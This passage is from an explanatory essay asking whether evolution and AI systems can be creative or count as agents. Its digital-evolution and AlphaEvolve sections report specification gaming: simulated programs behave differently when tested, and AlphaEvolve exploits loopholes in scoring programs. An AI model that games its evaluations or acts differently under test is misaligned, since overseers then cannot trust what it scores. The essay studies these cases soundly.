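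The painter was lucky, and another night in the dark room would almost certainly spoil a canvas, whereas oysters make pearls by a regular process. The dark room case therefore shows at most that creative work is not accidental, and something can be non-accidental without being intended. Pearson and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, though the guitar has no intentions. Langland-Hassan thinks that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, so that songs can come from his subconscious without being flukes.

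Gaut himself describes creative work that happens without the maker's attention. While writing *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell would often go to bed unable to solve a problem and wake up knowing the answer. Russell had a purpose, but he did not evaluate the steps that led to the solution. Gaut calls this passive creativity and thinks active creativity is more common and more important in the arts.

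### Praise and responsibility

Paul and Stokes appeal to praise to get from "not by accident" to "on purpose". They argue that we praise people when we call them creative, and that praise is appropriate only for things people are responsible for, so the creative process must depend on the intentional actions of an agent. They offer three supporting arguments and admit that none is conclusive alone.

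If someone calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative and is asked why, they will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor and what he was trying to express. Paul and Stokes conclude that even a judgement about a painting is partly a judgement about how someone made it.

They also say that "That sunset is creative" seems to be nonsense, and that anyone who said "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" would seem to misunderstand the word "creative."

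Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants produce equivalents of all our art and technology by instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity.

Maggie's answer is good evidence that the process matters, but not that it must be intentional. A palaeontologist explaining why a dinosaur's horns are remarkable would also talk about how they came about. The sentence about *Guernica* sounds wrong partly because we know that Picasso painted it. The inhabitants of the instinctive world either keep making the same things or make a new tool whenever they meet a new problem. If they keep making the same things, their lack of novelty already explains why they are not creative. If they make new tools, it is much less obvious that they lack creativity.

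What sounds like nonsense can also change. Pearson and colleagues searched Google's collection of books and found that the phrase "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017, with a recent rise in news articles too. They concede that some sentences containing the phrase may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for use in creative work, so its rise is weak evidence of what people believe. But the rise makes it harder to argue from what everyone would naturally say.

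### Boden's three kinds of creativity in biology

Currie and Turner ask how much we would lose by giving up the second premise, rather than offering a decisive counterexample to it. They begin by comparing evolution with the processes that Boden finds in creative people. Boden describes creativity in terms of a conceptual space, which one can think of as the range of possible solutions to a problem.

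**Combinatorial creativity** combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In chess-boxing, for example, players alternate between chess and boxing. In biology, sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, bacteria pass genes directly to one another, and a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Existing traits can also have new effects in a new place. Cane toads spread rapidly after people brought them to Australia, and the toads at the front of the invasion are now more active and feed faster than those in areas the species colonized earlier.

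**Exploratory creativity** searches the space, as de Mestral did when he tried nylon. Evolution searches a space of possible bodies instead of ideas. Currie and Turner picture this search as movement across an adaptive landscape like Wright's.

**Transformational creativity** changes the space itself, for example by dropping a rule that everyone took for granted. Once many-celled organisms evolved, bodies could grow much larger than a single cell can, and cells could specialise in different tasks. On a smaller scale, earthworms change the soil and so affect what else can live there. Currie and Turner respond to the objection that evolution rarely does anything as dramatic as producing the many-celled body. They argue that human transformations are just as rare if we count only inventions like agriculture and the printing press, and just as common if we include smaller ones like Velcro.

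Some of these comparisons are closer than others. Recombination literally puts existing parts together. "Exploration" is looser. De Mestral could think about nylon before making anything from it and could accept a worse version on the way to a better one, whereas selection works against worse versions. But Boden defines the three kinds of creativity by what happens to the space of possibilities, so a process can fit her definitions without having a purpose.

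### Evolutionary flair

Boden's categories leave out purpose and understanding, which are part of what Gaut calls flair. Currie and Turner respond by borrowing Gaut's distinction between what is essential to creativity and what is only a vehicle for it. Gaut applied this to imagination, which people often use to create things but which may not be essential to creativity. Currie and Turner say that purpose and understanding are likewise means by which agents like us create, and that other creative processes may work differently.

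They therefore propose a kind of flair that needs no agent. A process has it if the process:

1. combines, explores or transforms in Boden's senses;
2. is sensitive to its context;
3. is spontaneous;
4. prompts inquiry into how its products came about.

Their main example is the ceratopsids, the horned dinosaurs that include *Triceratops*. All of them had variations on one design, with a frill at the back of the skull, often a large horn on the nose, and sometimes two more on the brow. Nobody who knew only the ancestral form could have predicted the variety that followed. That variety depended on the ancestors' anatomy and each lineage's surroundings, and palaeontologists are still trying to explain it.

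Currie and Turner also use this account to answer the objection that evolution is like spilling paint because mutation is random. Even if mutation is random, selection is not, and it makes the results depend on the environment.

The last three conditions are easy to meet. A thunderstorm is sensitive to its surroundings, hard to predict and rewarding to study. The fourth condition depends on whether anyone is curious about the process, rather than on the process itself. The storm fails only the first condition, because it does not build new variants out of old ones. Evolutionary flair therefore depends mostly on cumulative variation and selection, and nobody denied that evolution has these.

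Evolutionary flair also includes nothing like evaluation. De Mestral could see that cotton was wearing out and change his plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, average fitness fell and nothing corrected the decline.

Currie and Turner consider recognising two kinds of creativity, one intentional and one not. They slightly prefer a single concept, because it would explain what the two have in common, but say that even accepting two kinds would be a major concession by their opponents. Recognising two kinds seems better, because it preserves the difference that interested Gaut, between de Mestral and the dinosaurs, and still lets biologists rightly call evolution creative.

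### Starting with the product

Currie and Turner's other argument is that a process is creative if its products are worth engaging with aesthetically and if learning how they arose deepens that engagement. Museum visitors can enjoy ceratopsid skulls as variations on a theme, much as they enjoy Monet's paintings of the same haystacks in different light, and learning how the skulls evolved makes them more interesting. Currie and Turner use "aesthetic" broadly enough to include appreciating good design, so Velcro can qualify too.

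Currie and Turner test the account on the Valles Caldera in New Mexico, where grassy meadows lie inside an ancient volcanic crater. The landscape is beautiful and fascinating, so the account implies that the geological processes that shaped it were creative. Currie and Turner are willing to accept this, and they would say the same of gemstones and meteorites. If creativity does not require an agent, they see little reason to insist that it requires life.

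The eruption that formed the crater probably lacks evolutionary flair. An eruption depends on local conditions and is hard to predict, and people want to know how it happened, but it does not produce variants and build on them. Currie and Turner's two arguments therefore probably support different conclusions about the crater.

A mud puddle is a harder case for the product-first account. Currie and Turner say that puddles usually seem less worth our attention, but that a puddle might be worth it in some contexts. Suppose a photographer exhibits pictures of one puddle, and thousands of people admire the cracks in its drying mud. If the exhibition makes the puddle worth engaging with, then the rain that formed it becomes creative months after it fell. If the photographer instead noticed something already there, then countless other puddles are worth engaging with too, and the account excludes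 almost nothing.

Currie and Turner also accept that Gaut's thrashing in the dark room was a creative process, since it produced a painting worth looking at. They say we are reluctant to call it creative because he deserves no praise for it. Their position is consistent, but most people find Gaut's example convincing. Pearson and colleagues reject product-first accounts because both experts and other people usually think it matters how a thing came about.

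In their conclusion, Currie and Turner suggest combining the two approaches. Aesthetic engagement would then indicate creativity only when it leads us to ask how something arose and we find that the process had something like flair. This would exclude most puddles, but only by again placing a condition on the process.

Even if one of these accounts succeeds, it does not show that evolution is an agent. Currie and Turner acknowledge that evolution "has nowhere to pin medals of praise". They aim to show that creativity doesn't require agency, so they cannot use evolution's creativity as evidence that it is an agent. Creative agency requires making new and valuable things through one's own purpose and judgement, and their account deliberately leaves out purpose and judgement.

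### Human creativity as variation and selection

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human creative thought is itself a process of blind variation and selective retention, in which people generate possibilities without knowing which will work and keep those that do. Dean Simonton developed the theory in psychology, and Dennett developed it in philosophy. Currie and Turner give the example of a songwriter who fills notebooks with hundreds of haphazard lyrics and uses only a few.

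The theory fits some famous discoveries. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé said he discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of snakes devouring their own tails. He did not dream of snakes in order to solve the problem, but he had to recognise that a ring was the answer. Someone who knew no chemistry could have had the same dream without learning anything from it.

How closely creative thinking resembles natural selection depends on how blind the variation is. Suppose one in 10,000 random tunes is worth keeping, and an experienced composer keeps one in 20 of those that come to mind. The composer's ideas are then 500 times as likely to be good as random ones, so something has guided them before any selection. Campbell and Simonton's theory allows for this. Paul and Stokes report that blindness in the theory comes in degrees, from random guesses to searches guided by rules of thumb.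 A defender could add that the composer acquired this guidance through earlier trial and error. But the more guidance the theory allows, the less the composer's thinking resembles mutation, which has none.

Selection also works differently in the two cases. The songwriter keeps a line because she thinks it fits the song, and she may be able to say what is wrong with the lines she rejects. She needs only one copy of it, whereas a variant in a population succeeds by multiplying, without anyone judging it.

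If Campbell is right, the second premise looks weaker, because human thought would be creative by generating and testing, which evolution also does. This strengthens the case that evolution is creative but does little to show that it is an agent, because a songwriter acts as an agent mainly in choosing which lines to keep and deciding what the song needs.

The theory also does not lower human beings to the level of natural selection. It would if a songwriter's judgement were only the survival of whichever lyrics happened to be copied most. Dennett thinks judgement can arise from many small processes that understand nothing, but that would explain the songwriter's judgement without showing that she has none.

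### Surprises from digital evolution

Computer simulations are an intermediate case, because people set them up but do not choose the results. In digital evolution, a program copies simulated creatures or other programs with random changes and keeps those that score best. Joel Lehman and many co-authors collected researchers' stories about it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

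In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed on land. Some became tall and stiff and fell over, which moved them quickly for as long as the test lasted. In another project, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. In one solution, the robot turned over and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground.

Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself too quickly. The surviving programs responded to the test's inputs by not copying themselves, then copied themselves quickly when back in the main population. This looks like playing dead, but the programs didn't need to know they were being tested.

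These results were new and surprising, and they scored well. They were less clearly valuable, because the researchers had often wanted something else. Sims wanted creatures that moved well but measured only their speed. The surprise came from the difference between his goal and this measurement, and the simulation had access only to the measurement.

### AlphaEvolve and the Erdős problems

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which replaces random mutation with language models. A user supplies a starting program and a program that scores results. The language models generate changes to the starting program, the scoring program tests them, and the system uses the best versions as the basis for further changes.

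AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) whose entries may be complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, and anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

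Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in their scoring programs. Like Sims's falling towers, its solutions could score well without being what anyone wanted, so the mathematicians had to write stricter tests.

It can also be hard to verify that a mathematical proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he did not know of the papers that solved them. Finding those papers was still useful.

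An early success came in January 2026 with problem 728 on Bloom's list, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system to produce a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, and Erdős's wording was unclear, so people had to work out which version he meant.

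### Who did what

De Mestral chose his problem, thought of possible solutions and judged them. The other cases divide this work:

| Product | Who set the problem | Where the candidates came from | What judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velcro | De Mestral | De Mestral | De Mestral |
| Ceratopsid frills | Nobody | Mutation and recombination | Nothing, though some survived and bred more than others |
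| Falling towers | Sims | Random changes | A measure of speed that Sims chose |
| 48-step matrix method | People at Google DeepMind | Language models | A scoring program |
| Proof of problem 728 | Erdős, with later clarification | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | Lean for the proof, people for the question |

Sims's towers had a human purpose, but no person or program understood the solution before it appeared. In the matrix case, the language models drew on what they had learned about programming and mathematics, so their suggestions were far from blind. The scoring program measured those suggestions without understanding anything. Nobody had flair if it requires one agent to do everything, though the people and machines together come close if a group can have it.

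The programmers do not deserve all the credit. Pearson and colleagues point out that the people who build a large generative system and those who write its prompts usually cannot foresee what it will produce. This is a good reason to look at what the system itself contributes. But Sims did not foresee the falling towers either, and surprise alone does not show that a system is an agent.

The philosopher Lindsay Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, allows that current AI may produce new and valuable things but denies that it has the agency or curiosity that creativity requires. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that following rules can be creative, but only for an agent. She argues that the rules of generative AI model some of the functions of agency without producing agency itself.

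*Can AI Create with flair?* argues that AI could have flair if we accept skill in place of understanding. Accepting skill seems reasonable for finding a proof, where a system can show its skill by solving many different problems. It is less convincing for choosing a problem, because deciding that a question is worth years of work depends on caring about the answer.

Pearson and colleagues propose that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A single success could be a fluke, but repeated success is evidence of the ability. Other evidence includes a stated intention, an explanation of how the work came about, and knowledge that someone designed the system for such work. On this view, intentions are evidence of creativity but not necessary for it, and a machine that kept producing masterpieces would be creative even if it could not say what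 it meant by them.

This explains why the dark-room painter does not count, since he could not do it again. Its implications for evolution are less clear. Pearson and colleagues say that people call evolution creative because it has repeatedly produced new forms, but they also say that a creative ability must be goal-directed, which they equate with being non-random. However, selection can be non-random without being goal-directed.

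In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2026) argues from two cases that computers can extend the creative use of a discipline's expertise, but that some uses of AI displace it and may reduce the value of doing science. A mathematician who receives a finished proof gains a theorem without having to find the idea that makes the proof work.

### Whether a reinforcement learner can deserve praise

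If creativity deserves praise and praise requires responsibility, a machine can be creative only if it can be responsible for what it does. Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that a reinforcement learner cannot be truly morally responsible for its actions.

His argument starts with an agent whose reward function gives it points for cheese and none for grapes. The agent might choose grapes by mistake or because it does not know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always choose cheese. If the reward function instead favours bad actions over good ones, an agent that knows what it is doing and acts competently will choose the bad ones.

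The agent also cannot learn to want something better, because the reward function sets the standard for everything it learns. Sripada concludes that the agent is not responsible for its bad actions, because it could not knowingly and competently choose good ones or use its learning to change its aims.

He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion:

- **A more complicated world:** the agent has more choices, but the same reward function still ranks them.
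- **Randomness:** occasional random actions make the agent less predictable without giving it any more control.
- **Learning the reward function:** the agent could choose among several reward functions, but it would need a higher one to choose by, and that one would be fixed.
- **A reward for doing whatever morality requires:** this agent might reason its way to better principles. But another could start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and it would have no motive to follow a moral principle even if it worked one out.
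- **A comparison with belief:** people who start with different beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards could come to share the right aims. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to the agent's estimates, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which beliefs improve, and that stays fixed.

Some cognitive scientists and philosophers think that people are reinforcement learners too. Sripada regards this as an open empirical question, but if they are right, his argument implies that people are not truly morally responsible either.

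If reinforcement learners are never responsible, as he concludes, and only the responsible can be creative, as Paul and Stokes argue, then AlphaGo was not creative when it beat Lee Sedol. If people are also reinforcement learners, then Picasso was not creative when he painted *Guernica* either. Most of us are more confident that Picasso was creative than we are that either argument is right.

The problem is probably that "responsible" has two meanings here. Sripada asks whether it is fair to praise or blame an agent morally, given that it did not choose what it cares about. Before crediting someone with a painting, we usually ask only whether it came from their own skill and judgement. A painter who cannot help wanting to paint still deserves credit for the picture. Similarly, a program trained to win at Go may be unable to try competently to lose, but it can still be what found the winning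 move.

Sripada's argument also treats the reward function as the agent's aim, but the network that ran to the right instead of to the coin was pursuing something else. He could reply that training gave the network this aim too, and the network did not choose it. This lack of choice would matter for moral blame, but not much for credit. AlphaGo searched ahead and evaluated positions before it moved, so it has a better claim to credit for its play than evolution has for the frills of *Triceratops*, which nothing planned.
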